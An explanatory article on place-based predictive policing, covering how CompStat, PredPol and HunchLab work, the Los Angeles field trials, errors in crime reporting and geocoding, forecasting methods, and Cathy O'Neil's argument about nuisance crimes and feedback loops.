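# Predictive policing by place: how CompStat, PredPol and HunchLab work and what they were built to predict

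## What place-based crime prediction is

Place-based crime prediction uses police records of past crimes to estimate where and when people are likely to report crime next, so that officers can patrol those places beforehand. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whose account appears in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), dates the idea of finding such places by algorithm to about 2009. The idea spread quickly through American police departments under the name "predictive policing". That name has since gone out of fashion, but forecasts remain a common part of police software. Three systems come up often in writing on the subject: the forecasting programs PredPol and HunchLab, and CompStat, an older method of managing a police department.

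### One shift with a forecast

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested maps from the forecasting model behind PredPol. The trials partly overlapped and lasted five to eight months each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), two of whom had co-founded the company, described the daily routine in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Once an hour, software on the department's records server sent out the date, time, type and address of each new burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. At four each morning, the program used the latest 365 days of these reports to score every 150-by-150-metre square in the division for the coming shifts. Commanders printed a map of the twenty highest-scoring squares, with a list of the nearest cross streets, and officers received it at roll call.

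Officers given the map were told to use whatever time they had between calls to "get in the box", and they chose what to do there. They logged their arrival and departure on the terminal in the car, and the average stop lasted about 20 minutes. In Southwest Division, the twenty squares covered 1.3% of the land. On a random half of the days there, a crime analyst had picked the squares by hand. Patrol officers couldn't tell which days these were because both kinds of map looked the same.

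Other departments asked for more time, including Seattle's, which told officers in 2013 to spend at least two hours of each shift in the boxes (Capitol Hill Seattle, 2013). PredPol's chief executive told Police Magazine that the company recommended 5% to 15% of a shift, or 36 minutes to an hour and 48 minutes of a twelve-hour shift. Being inside a box gives an officer no extra legal power. MuckRock's *PredPol manual offers a look into the world of policing pre-crime* made public the company's training manual, in which PredPol acknowledged that a forecast is not probable cause, the standard American police must meet before they arrest someone.

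A program divides a city into equal squares called grid cells. A cell that the program or an analyst selects for patrol during a shift is called a prediction box. Cells are selected by rank, which is useful for comparing one block with another, but a high rank does not mean that a crime is likely. *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*, by Azavea, the Philadelphia firm that made HunchLab, explains that HunchLab calculates an expected number of crimes for each cell and shift, and gives 0.05 burglaries as an example. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events and the one Azavea used, an expected count of 0.05 means a probability of 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%, that at least one burglary happens in that cell during the shift.

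### Places and people

Police make forecasts about individuals as well as places. *Predictive Policing* (Perry, McInnis and colleagues, 2013), the RAND Corporation's guide for police departments, became the standard reference for both kinds. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), the guide covers forecasts of where and when crimes will happen, who will offend and who will become a victim, along with methods for finding suspects in past crimes. Only the forecasts of where and when are place-based.

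PredPol marked squares on a map, whereas Chicago's Strategic Subjects List named people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the list, which the city's police department piloted in 2013. The department listed the people it estimated to be at highest risk of gun violence and referred them to local police. The sergeant in charge of Seattle's program told Capitol Hill Seattle, "We're not targeting people," which was correct as a description of the program's output.

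A forecast is place-based because of what it estimates, and a department can produce one from a good deal of information about people. In a companion test that Mohler and colleagues ran in Kent, England, the police analyst who placed boxes by hand worked mainly from the homes, workplaces and associates of prolific offenders, but the result was still a map of places.

### Why anyone expects crime to cluster

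Place-based crime prediction depends on crime being unevenly distributed. A hotspot is a small area with far more recorded crime than its surroundings. In the classic measurement, Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues analyzed 323,979 calls to Minneapolis police in the year to December 1986. Half of the calls came from 3% of the city's addresses and intersections, according to Hunt's *From Crime Mapping to Crime Forecasting* (2019), a history from the US National Institute of Justice. Calls for police are a broader category than crimes, but a later Seattle study, also cited by Hunt, counted crime incidents. To account for half of those incidents, police would have had to target four times as many people as places.

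Crime clusters partly because some places have lasting features that make crime easy. Ferguson's example is a petrol station that stays open late, where people gather and get into fights. A more general explanation is routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in the 1970s. According to the theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet at one place and time and no capable guardian is there. Because people go to work, park their cars and go out drinking on fairly regular schedules, these meetings should recur in the same places at the same hours. HunchLab's designers offered police departments variables for each part of the theory: the concentration of known offenders near a cell, counts of residents or cars as targets, and the GPS tracks of patrol cars as a measure of guardianship.

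The other reason is that offenders return to places they know. A near repeat is a crime that follows soon after a similar crime at a nearby address. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) write that the risk nearby jumps after the first crime, then falls to its usual level over weeks or months. They suggest that burglars return to familiar areas. Shootings show a similar pattern, perhaps because of retaliation. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University and a colleague found that a second shooting within 400 feet (about 120 metres) was 33% more likely than expected in the two weeks after the first.

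Paul and Patricia Brantingham's environmental criminology treats a crime as the intersection of a law, an offender, a target and a place, and argues that place is the key element. According to Hunt, an offender who has spent time learning a neighbourhood has made a kind of investment in it, which helps explain why crimes cluster there. The argument suits some offences much better than others. Burglary and car theft happen at an address that a patrol car can pass, but Ferguson said he knew of no use of predictive policing for fraud, white-collar crime or crimes within families.

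Compared with the lasting features of a place, near repeats probably matter less for burglary than the attention they get would suggest. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), the paper on which PredPol's model rests, Mohler, Short and colleagues studied 5,376 burglaries reported by residents of part of the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles in 2004 and 2005. They estimated that about 13% followed from an earlier burglary, and that some 63% of this group struck the same house again. That leaves roughly 5% of all the burglaries as near repeats in the strict sense, at a different address. This is one estimate for one area, but it fits with later evaluations funded by the National Institute of Justice, which found that police departments were likely to overestimate how many near-repeat burglaries they had.

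The two causes are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same pattern on a map. Two burglaries on one street in a fortnight may be the work of one burglar who came back, or of two strangers who each noticed the same unlit alley. Reinhart and Greenhouse showed that spatial and temporal patterns are generally confounded in crime data, so an analysis of only one can confuse the two. A burglar working his way along a street is a short-term problem, and the box should move when he does, whereas an unlit alley will still be there next year and may be better addressed with a street lamp than a patrol car.

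### From a record to a prevented crime

A forecast prevents nothing by itself. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that predictive policing consists of an analysis and, more essentially, of what police do in response. For a map of boxes to reduce crime, a chain of five things has to hold:

1. The crime enters police records.
2. The records predict later crime.
3. Officers go to the places on the map.
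4. Their presence deters people who would have offended there.
5. Those people do not commit the crime somewhere else.

Victims do not report every burglary or car theft, so a block where few people call the police will look safer than it is. Prediction also tends to fail where crime is rare. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon. According to Hunt, the early results suggested that a simple model could do as well as the others where crime was common, but that even sophisticated models did badly where it was rare.

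Good predictions can also go unused. Ratcliffe's team had found a real pattern in Philadelphia's shootings, but the project did not prevent repeat shootings. He said this was mainly because the police lacked the resources to act on the pattern. In Los Angeles, officers went to the boxes when they had time, which depended on how many calls came in.

Mohler and colleagues proposed that patrols deter crime when someone who lives or works near a box sees an officer there and holds off from offending for a while. The effect must outlast the visit to prevent much crime, since a 20-minute stop covers less than 3% of a twelve-hour shift. They cited some evidence that it fades after about two hours. A thief who sees the patrol car may also move a few streets away and steal there, which criminologists call displacement. A department that counts crimes only inside its boxes will mistake displacement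 for success.

Researchers have spent most of their effort on prediction. At the same workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies. In 155 of them, researchers tested algorithms on past data without examining whether police could use the results to reduce crime. The other six were randomised field tests, and only three of those accounted for displacement. A claim that one program is twice as accurate as another therefore concerns only prediction, and using the more accurate program might not reduce crime.

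### CompStat, PredPol and HunchLab

The three systems differ in what they take in and what comes out.

| System | Start | Maker | Input | Output | Does it forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompStat | Weekly meetings from January 1994 | New York City Police Department | Maps and counts of recent crime | Commanders' decisions about where to send officers and what to do there | No |
| PredPol | Model published and first Los Angeles trial begun in 2011 | Researchers at UCLA and Santa Clara University, then the company PredPol | Type, place and time of past crimes | A map of prediction boxes for each shift | Yes |
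| HunchLab | Prototype about 1998 | Azavea | Past crimes, with optional data such as weather, events and the location of bars | Expected number of crimes per cell and shift, which the program turns into patrol areas | Yes, as its main purpose from version 2.0 |

PredPol was the narrower of the two programs. Upturn, a research group that catalogued such tools, lists only the type, location and time of crimes as inputs to PredPol's forecasts. The company later renamed the product Geolitica, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime programs, lists it as no longer active.

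Azavea's *Why We Sold HunchLab* traces HunchLab to an early-warning tool that the company's founder built while working for the Philadelphia police. The tool compared new crime reports with old ones and alerted people to sudden rises. In 2011, Urciuoli and Cheetham's *Web-Based Data Mining, Risk Forecasting and Near-Repeat Pattern Analysis* described HunchLab as software for crime analysis and mapping, with forecasting features still to come. Forecasting became the product's main function with version 2.0.

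Unlike PredPol and HunchLab, CompStat is a way of managing police, and it doesn't calculate where crime will happen next. The Police Executive Research Forum, a membership body for police leaders, calls it a "performance management system". Senior officers meet to review maps and figures of recent crime, and they hold commanders responsible for acting on them. Popular accounts often get this wrong. *Justice in the age of big data* (TED Ideas, 2017), an excerpt from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, describes PredPol and then says that New York City "uses a similar program, called CompStat".

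CompStat and predictive policing are easily confused, partly because William Bratton was involved in both. He made CompStat famous as head of the New York police in the 1990s, and in 2008, as chief in Los Angeles, he began working with federal officials on what Hunt describes as a new approach called "predictive policing". Sending patrol cars to the scenes of last week's crimes also involves a guess about the future. Police call this "cops-on-the-dots", a phrase Mohler and colleagues quote in their account of CompStat in Los Angeles. Sergeants made the same guess before there were computers, when they sent extra officers to streets they thought were bad, but they didn't usually write it down in a form that someone could check. The Los Angeles analysts did so during the trial, because they had to choose particular squares before each shift began.

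## How reported crimes become counts on a map

The Los Angeles forecasts needed four facts about each crime: its type, date, time and address. Someone had to supply these, usually after the offender had left. Suppose a woman leaves her house at 150 Main Street at eight in the morning, comes home at six and finds the back door forced and a laptop gone. Before this burglary can affect a forecast, somebody has to call the police, and an officer has to write a report and choose an offence code. Software then has to convert the address to a point on a map and reduce the ten hours she was out to a single time.

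### Whether anyone calls

Most American burglaries are never reported to the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not the police heard of them. From its responses, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that police learned of 47.9% of violent crimes and 30.5% of property crimes in 2024, the latest year with published shares. Among property crimes, the share was 75.0% for vehicle theft, 40.7% for burglary and trespassing, and 25.4% for other thefts. Some victims think the crime is too trivial to report or expect the police to do nothing, and others fear reprisal.

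These shares include crimes that police discovered themselves, because the survey treats a crime as reported if police were already at the scene. They are also less certain than usual, because the bureau tested a new questionnaire on half of its 2024 sample and based the estimates on the other half. The shares for property crime barely changed from the year before, but the share for robbery rose from 42.4% to 73.4% and the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46.0% to 23.6%. The changes for robbery and for rape and sexual assault were statistically significant by the bureau's test, but it is hard to see why victims would have changed their habits so much in one year.

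The new questionnaire found more crime than the old one. According to Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported, although the new version also found considerably more vehicle theft. For burglary and trespassing in 2024, the old version gave a rate of 12.0 per 1,000 households and the new one 14.0. If none of the additional burglaries were reported, the share known to police would be about 35% instead of 40.7%. No newer share is available yet, because Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, do not give one, and the bureau plans to publish its final report in 2027.

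### The report and its code

If the woman on Main Street does call, an officer writes up what happened and gives it an offence code, which determines whether the crime enters the forecast. The Los Angeles program took in burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. If the burglar had forced the door and fled empty-handed, one officer might have recorded an attempted burglary and another vandalism, and only the first report would have reached the program. Officers can choose the wrong code by mistake, or on purpose to improve a district's figures.

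One report can also contain several crimes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (2026) defines an incident as one or more offences by the same offender, or by a group acting together, at the same time and place. If the burglar also stole the woman's car, that would be one incident with two offences. A database that stores only one code per incident would omit either the burglary or the car theft.

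Ordinary clerical errors can also distort the counts. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, warns that some data files have no unique identifier for each case, which makes it easy to count a crime twice. Others list the place where a crime was reported as the place where it happened. If enough victims report burglaries at a police station, a map made from such a file will show a hotspot there.

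### From an address to a point

Geocoding turns an address into map coordinates. The software looks up the address in a reference file, which in North America often lists only the range of house numbers on each block. With such a file, it puts 150 Main Street halfway along the 100 block, wherever the house really stands. Andresen, Malleson and Steenbeek (2020), in *Minimum geocoding match rates*, cite an earlier test by Jerry Ratcliffe in which this method put 5% to 7.5% of addresses in the wrong census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood, and more than half on the wrong plot of land. A grid cell is larger than a plot and smaller than a tract, so the share of addresses put in the wrong cell should fall between those figures.

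Researchers can measure the error directly when a second record shows where something happened. In Sweden, *Quantifying the Geographical (Un)reliability of Police Data* compared police locations for burning cars with those of the fire and rescue services and found a median difference of 83 metres. A team including Gerell and Yoo checked more than 1,000 shootings in Wilmington, North Carolina, against sensors that locate gunfire by sound. Most addresses were accurate, and the average error under street geocoding was about 60 feet (18 metres). But in over 10% of cases, someone had copied the location wrongly, which made the error larger.

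An error in a crime's recorded location can put it in the wrong grid cell. If the crime is equally likely to have happened anywhere in a square cell of side L, and the error shifts it a distance d, shorter than L, in a random direction, the chance that it ends up in a different cell is (4dL − d²)/(πL²). For a 150-metre cell, an error of 18 metres moves the crime to the wrong cell about 15% of the time, and an error of 83 metres does so about 61% of the time. The wrong cell is usually next to the right one, but officers with a map of 150-metre boxes may then patrol the wrong side of a main road.

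Poor addresses seem to do particular harm to the geocoding of burglaries. Hart and Zandbergen (2012) singled out burglary for this reason in *Effects of Data Quality on Predictive Hotspot Mapping*, which analysed over 400,000 records from six US police agencies. Better reference files can help. *The impact of geocoding method on the positional accuracy of residential burglaries* found that the average error from street geocoding was four times as large as the error from Google's data in a suburban area and five times as large in a city.

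Some records never get a point on the map. An officer may misspell the street, or write "Main Street" in a town that has a North Main and a South Main. Brimicombe, Brimicombe and Li add that many crimes happen in places with no address. Other records name only the block. ILSSC (2016), a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, that studies crime and place, fills in such addresses with a random house number, so a burglary recorded at "2300 Culver Avenue" might be mapped at 2345. This is reasonable for comparing neighbourhoods, but it adds noise to a forecast for small cells.

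Analysts often treat 85% as the minimum match rate, which is the share of records the software can find a location for. The number comes from simulations by Ratcliffe, who deleted Australian crime records at random, 1% at a time, until the ranking of areas changed significantly. Andresen and colleagues ran similar simulations for cities in five countries and found that lower rates were generally good enough. But both studies assume that records go missing at random, and *Address matching bias* showed that popular mapping software drops them systematically. If a new housing estate is missing from the street file, a department can match 95% of its records and still show no crime on the estate.

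### From a window to a time

A burglary victim who was out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. may know only that the burglar came between those times. In their 2011 study, Mohler and colleagues dated each burglary to the midpoint of the interval in which it could have happened, which here is 1 p.m. The midpoint can be wrong by up to half the interval, or five hours. For a family returning from a two-week holiday, the error could be as much as seven days. Their burglary would also be dated a week before they discovered it, so it might never appear in a count of the last seven days.

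The alternative is to spread the crime over its window, which criminologists call aoristic analysis. If the police day shift ends at four, eight of the woman's ten hours fall in the day shift and two in the evening shift, so the shifts receive 0.8 and 0.2 of a burglary. This treats every hour in the window as equally likely. Burglars may well prefer some hours, but the method doesn't invent a precise time that nobody knows. *Evaluating temporally weighted kernel density methods for predicting the next event location* (Porter and Reich, 2012) applies a version of this method to crimes from Baltimore County, Maryland. Porter and Reich had to leave out about 11% of the county's crimes, which had no valid location or no valid time window.

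### From points to features

A forecasting model calculates its predictions from input variables called features. The simplest feature is the number of recorded incidents in a cell over the last week, month or year. Another is the number of days since the last incident. The table gives invented figures for burglaries in three cells.

| Cell | Last 7 days | Last 30 days | Last 365 days | Days since last burglary | Rank by 7-day count | Rank by 365-day count |
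|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1st | 3rd |
| B | 0 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2nd | 2nd |

A department with one car to spare would send it to cell A if it used the weekly count and to cell B if it used the yearly count. The weekly count is the better guide if a burglar has just started working in A and is likely to return. But B's quiet week is little evidence that the risk there has fallen. A cell that averages 14 burglaries a year averages 0.27 a week, and under the Poisson distribution it would have no burglaries in about 76% of weeks even if its risk never changed.

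Cell A's bad week may also be due to chance. In a grid of 8,100 cells that each averaged three burglaries a year, about thirteen cells would have two or more in any given week by chance. A program that ranks cells by weekly counts will pick out these cells, and most of them will return to normal whether or not police patrol them.

Real data are even sparser. Mohler and colleagues divided an 18-by-18-kilometre area of Los Angeles into 8,100 cells, each 200 metres on a side. The area had 2,627 burglaries in 2005, or about seven a day, so more than 99.9% of the cells had none on an average day, and at least two-thirds had none all year.

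Past counts still predict well because places change slowly and a count over many months averages out much of the chance variation. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) forecast robberies in Dallas with a machine-learning model that did only slightly better than past counts.

### Windows, weights and density maps

The Los Angeles trials used a 365-day sliding window, which moved forward one day at a time. A full year is useful because it includes every season once, but the cutoff is abrupt. A burglary counts fully on its 365th day and not at all the day after, although nothing about the street has changed.

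Analysts can make a time cutoff less abrupt by giving older crimes less weight. To choose places for the Philadelphia foot patrol experiment, Ratcliffe and his colleagues weighted crimes from the most recent year by 1.0, from the year before by 0.5, and from the year before that by 0.25. A corner with 10 crimes in the latest year and 4 in each of the two earlier years would score 10 + 2 + 1 = 13. A corner that went from 12 crimes to 8 to 4 had more crime in total, 24 against 18, but would score only 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The weights favour places where crime is rising, but older crimes still add to the score.

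Grid cells have edges in space as well. Two burglaries on opposite sides of a cell boundary may be ten metres apart and still add one each to different cells. A kernel density map avoids this problem by replacing each crime with a small hill of risk, highest at the crime itself and lower further out, and adding the hills together. In the notation of Porter and Reich, the estimated density at location s and time t is

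f(s | t) = Σ wᵢ(t) · K(distance from s to crime i; θ)

Here K is the shape of the hill, θ is its width, or bandwidth, and wᵢ(t) is the weight of crime i, which can shrink as the crime gets older. The weights add up to one. With a bell-shaped hill and a bandwidth of 100 metres, a crime adds 61% as much risk 100 metres away as it does where it happened, and 14% as much 200 metres away.

A narrow bandwidth makes the map follow the chance locations of individual crimes, while a wide one spreads risk over places where the crime can't happen. Mohler and colleagues noted that a commercial zone with no homes to burgle may lie 100 metres from a residential street. A standard statistical procedure gave them a bandwidth of about 300 metres for the background part of their model, but 130 metres captured more of the later burglaries.

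They also tested an established type of density map that gives each burglary a weight of 1/((1 + t)(1 + d)), where t is its age in weeks and d its distance in half-cell widths. A burglary on the same spot three weeks ago counts for a quarter as much as one there today, and so does a burglary last week half a cell away. The original version ignored anything more than 400 metres away or about two months old. The researchers found that limits of 200 metres and 39 weeks would have captured the most burglaries in 2005. They chose these limits after seeing the results for one area and one year, so the exact numbers may not apply to other cities. Still, a longer period and a smaller area are what one would expect if most of the risk comes from the place itself.

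### Crime recorded and crime committed

None of these methods can recover a burglary that nobody reported. Nationally, most of the crimes missing from police records seem never to have been reported. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, compared the FBI's rate of rape, robbery and aggravated assault, which comes from police records, with the rate of serious violence that people in the survey said had reached the police. The two rates were close in most years from 2000 to 2019, despite some differences in definitions and populations, which suggests that police records contain about as much serious violence as people say the police heard about, at least in the national totals.

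*When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) recommends consulting both police records and the survey to judge whether crime has changed. That is good advice for a country, but a police department can't follow it for a single grid cell, because the 2024 survey estimates rest on about 69,000 households across the United States and most 150-metre squares contain none of them. Police records are often the only data for a cell, and patrols can add to those records when officers discover offences that nobody would have reported.

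Unreported burglaries distort a forecast mainly when the share that victims report varies from place to place. If the share were the same everywhere, the cells would keep roughly the same order. Suppose one cell has 20 burglaries in a year and 35% of the victims call the police, while another has 12 and 75% call. The records will show seven burglaries in the first cell and nine in the second, so the patrol car will go to the second. Checking the forecast against next year's records would not expose the mistake, because victims in the first cell would still be reporting a smaller share.

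## Which crimes are counted: violent, property and nuisance offences

Uneven reporting affects some crimes much more than others, so a forecast depends heavily on which crimes a department puts into it. The Los Angeles trials used only burglary and two kinds of vehicle crime. A department that added drug possession or public drinking would get a different map and might send patrols to different streets. American writers usually describe this choice with two FBI categories, Part I and Part II offences. Most Part I offences are property crimes, so it is a mistake to treat the categories as another way of saying violent crime and nuisance crime, as some of these writers do.

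### The FBI's two lists

The FBI has collected crime figures from police departments since 1930. Its traditional division, as the FBI's *Offense Definitions* (2008) sets it out, looks like this:

| Category | Offences | What police send the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Part I, violent | Criminal homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault | Offences known to police, and arrests |
| Part I, property | Burglary, larceny-theft, motor vehicle theft, arson | Offences known to police, and arrests |
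| Part II | Simple assault, forgery, fraud, embezzlement, handling stolen property, vandalism, weapons offences, prostitution, other sex offences, drug offences, gambling, offences against the family, driving under the influence, liquor law violations, drunkenness, disorderly conduct, vagrancy, curfew violations and most other offences | Arrests only |

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025) counts ten Part I offences because it includes two kinds of human trafficking.

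The last column matters for prediction because the FBI's figures for Part II offences, such as vandalism, count only arrests. If someone slashes a woman's tyres and the police never catch him, her report adds nothing to those figures. Part II figures therefore depend partly on what police decide to do. According to *Low Level Crime*, arrest rates for simple assault rose by 130% from the early 1980s to about the end of the 1990s. Many researchers attribute this to policies that required officers to make arrests in domestic violence cases, rather than to a surge in assaults.

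The founders of the FBI's program chose the Part I offences because they were serious, happened regularly in all parts of the country and were likely to come to the attention of the police. But the list only loosely reflects seriousness. Part I includes larceny-theft of any value, such as shoplifting or stealing a bicycle, while embezzlement and incest are in Part II.

"Nuisance crime" is an informal name for low-level offences such as vagrancy, public drinking and possession of small amounts of drugs. These are only some of the Part II offences. Vagrancy is itself a broad label, covering "vagabondage, begging, loitering, etc." in a list of reporting definitions from the National Academies.

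Dividing crime into only violent and nuisance offences leaves out property crimes such as burglary. In 1996, property crimes made up almost 90% of the Part I total, according to CliffsNotes' *Part I Offenses*, a study guide. PredPol also began with property crime. Two of its founders worked with Los Angeles burglary detectives on an algorithm to predict it, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by the news site and Gizmodo.

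### The newer reporting system

Since the late 1980s, police have been able to use a more detailed system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). It covers 81 offences, 71 in Group A and ten in Group B. Police still report only arrests for Group B offences, according to the FBI's *National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*.

NIBRS also sorts offences by their presumed victim, into crimes against persons, crimes against property and crimes against society, such as prostitution. This gives property crime its own category, but the new categories don't show how the police learned of an offence. An assault is a crime against a person whether the victim dialled 911 or an officer saw it.

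The other large change is that NIBRS accepts up to ten offences per incident. Under the old system's "hierarchy rule", police usually reported only the most serious one. If a burglar badly beat a householder, the FBI received an aggravated assault and no burglary. The Congressional Research Service reviewed several studies and found no significant change in reported crime rates when departments switched, despite fears of an apparent jump. The effect may be larger in small or low-crime places.

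The FBI planned to accept only NIBRS data from January 2021, but too many departments weren't ready. In 2023, 73.2% of agencies used NIBRS and 12.0% still used the old format. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) draws on 17,075 agencies that used one or the other. News From The States' *Preliminary FBI data shows sharp drop in violent crime* reports that more than 15,000 of them used NIBRS, so at most about 2,000 still used the old format.

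None of this restricts what a forecasting program can use. PredPol used an automatic feed of a department's own crime reports, so the hierarchy rule need not have affected its forecasts. The feed could include drug arrests as easily as burglaries, and departments chose which crimes the program would predict.

### O'Neil's argument for leaving nuisance crimes out

The best-known objection to loading nuisance crimes comes from O'Neil (2017), in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics" because whoever builds one has to choose what is important enough to include. She applies this to police departments, which choose when setting up PredPol whether to load only Part I crimes or Part II crimes as well.

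O'Neil points out that many nuisance crimes would go unrecorded if no officer were there to see them, and she holds that they are endemic in many poor neighbourhoods. If a department includes them in its data, the forecast will direct more officers to those neighbourhoods. The officers may be hoping to stop burglaries, but every patrol has slow periods, and an officer who sees two teenagers drinking from a bottle in a paper bag will stop them. That stop adds another dot to the map, which leads the program to direct police back to the area. O'Neil calls this a "pernicious feedback loop".

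People who repeat O'Neil's argument often leave out her concession that data on antisocial behaviour might help PredPol predict where serious crimes will happen. She would still discard the data, because she thinks the harm from the feedback loop outweighs that benefit. She takes the same view of the risk scores that judges use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and says that fairness is worth a loss of accuracy "in some cases".

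A test showing that nuisance crimes improve a forecast would therefore not refute her, but the size of the improvement would still matter. Missing one additional robbery in a hundred for the sake of fairness is much easier to defend than missing one in three. The people robbed would often live in the same poor neighbourhoods that she wants to protect.

O'Neil mistakenly describes Part I crimes as "violent offenses that include homicide, arson and assault". Arson is a property crime in the FBI's classification, and so are burglary and car theft, which she had just given as examples of serious crime. The error doesn't undermine her main argument, but her remedy of loading only Part I crimes would produce a forecast made up mostly of thefts and burglaries, which a reader might not expect. The forecast would also leave out vandalism and simple assault, Part II offences whose victims often do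 call the police.

She also objects to the crimes that police leave off the map. She writes that officers could look for crimes among the rich, such as the frauds that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Her criticism of police priorities is fair, but patrols outside banks would do little to stop fraud.

### Sorting crimes by how police learn of them

O'Neil's argument depends on who noticed the crime, so it makes sense to sort crimes directly by whether police usually learn of them from a caller or from an officer who was there.

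| Offence | FBI category | How police usually learn of it | Effect of more patrols on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | Part I, property | The victim comes home and calls | Small |
| Car theft | Part I, property | The owner calls | Small |
| Robbery | Part I, violent | The victim or a witness calls | Small, though an officer may see one |
| Assault | Part I if aggravated, otherwise Part II | The victim or a witness calls, or an officer comes across a fight | Moderate, mainly for minor assaults |
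| Drug possession | Part II | An officer stops or searches someone | Large |
| Public drinking | Part II | An officer sees it, or a resident complains | Large |

The last column describes only the effect on records. Patrols may also prevent burglaries, which would lower the count for a better reason.

Burglary and car theft are at the top because the offender has usually gone by the time anyone notices, so an officer who drives past twice as often will seldom discover twice as many. Drug possession is at the other end because neither buyer nor seller has any reason to call the police. If officers search twice as many people on one corner, they will probably record more possession there, even if no more people are carrying drugs.

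The division works better for individual records than for types of crime. A tenant may phone about dealing on the stairs, or an officer may find a small bag of drugs in someone's pocket, and both can be recorded under a drug code. A department following the spirit of O'Neil's argument could keep the first record and drop the second if its files showed who started the encounter. The Markup looked at police reports from places where PredPol had made predictions and found that arrests in some neighbourhoods seemed to come mostly from calls for service, while in others many came from officers who had approached someone without any report of a crime.

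PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used "crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves". Experts and police told the reporters that the data also included incidents reported by officers. In Elgin, Illinois, officers made 121 arrests at one housing complex between January 2018 and mid-October 2020. Many were for domestic abuse, several for outstanding warrants, and some for minor offences, including a handful for trespassing. The deputy chief said the algorithm had used these incidents along with 911 calls.

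The forecasts for the complex covered burglaries, vehicle crimes, robberies and violent crimes. An arrest on an old warrant seems unlikely to have raised a burglary forecast, unless the department had recorded it under a broader type of crime. The domestic abuse arrests could more easily have counted as violent crime, and many of those probably began with a call. Even so, the deputy chief's account doesn't fit MacDonald's description very well.

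Choosing crimes that victims report also doesn't limit what officers do once they reach a box. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol predicted assaults 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, only four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the others for outstanding warrants or drug possession. The Markup couldn't establish whether the forecasts had brought the officers there. PredPol said Jacksonville received repeated predictions because it had set up too many shifts.

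If a department forecasts from assault reports alone, its drug arrests do not affect the next map. This protects the forecast from the feedback loop that O'Neil describes, but it does not help a tenant whom an officer has already arrested for possession.

### What departments put into the program

Departments soon predicted more than the three crimes in the Los Angeles trials. The companion test in Kent used a wider list, although those three were the most common types in the study as a whole, according to Upturn. Upturn's entry for PredPol lists seven types of crime the program tried to predict: burglary, car theft, other theft, robbery, assault, battery and drug crime. The founders designed the program for property crimes, which do not include the last three.

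The Markup's files give a fuller picture. They contain more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021, including these:

| Department | Crime types among its predictions |
|---|---|
| Boone County, Indiana | Drug crimes |
| Niles, Illinois | Drug crimes |
| Piscataway, New Jersey | Drug crimes; drunk driving and traffic |
| Clovis, California | Drug crimes; sexual assault |
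| Birmingham, Alabama | Sexual assault |
| Fort Myers, Florida | Sexual assault |
| Grass Valley, California | Assaults and weapons crimes, combined with commercial burglaries and car accidents |
| Jacksonville, Texas | Assault; vehicle burglary |
| Elgin, Illinois | Burglary, vehicle crime, robbery, violent crime |

Only four of the 38 agencies used PredPol to predict drug crime, so O'Neil's worry about nuisance offences applied directly to few of them. In Piscataway, though, the program made nearly 9,600 drug predictions in 828 days, or about twelve a day.

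PredPol had advised against this. MacDonald said that when the company set up an agency's account, it told the agency "not to include event types without clear victimization that can include officer discretion", and he gave drug offences as an example. That advice would exclude most nuisance crimes too, but the company didn't enforce it. MacDonald wrote that if agencies later added other types, "that is up to them".

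Piscataway's police chief, Thomas Mosier, said he didn't recall any instructions about which crimes to avoid, but the company may still have given them. He also said he formed a low opinion of the program when he took over as chief, which suggests the department signed up under someone else. Upturn's list includes drug crime, which is harder to reconcile with the policy. PredPol may have changed its advice, or Upturn may have recorded what the program could do rather than what the company recommended.

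Drunk driving poses the same problem as drugs because police find much of it by stopping drivers. Piscataway's predictions for drunk driving and traffic fell on main roads near commercial areas, where one would expect officers to make stops. Grass Valley included car accidents, which are not always crimes.

The company also advised agencies not to predict sex crimes. These crimes have clear victims, but many never go to the police. According to City Journal's *Measuring What Matters*, women's reasons include embarrassment, fear and guilt, and these feelings depend partly on how police treat people who come forward. If a department treats victims better in one district, more of them may report, and the forecast will show that district as more dangerous. A patrol car outside a home is also unlikely to stop a sexual assault inside it.

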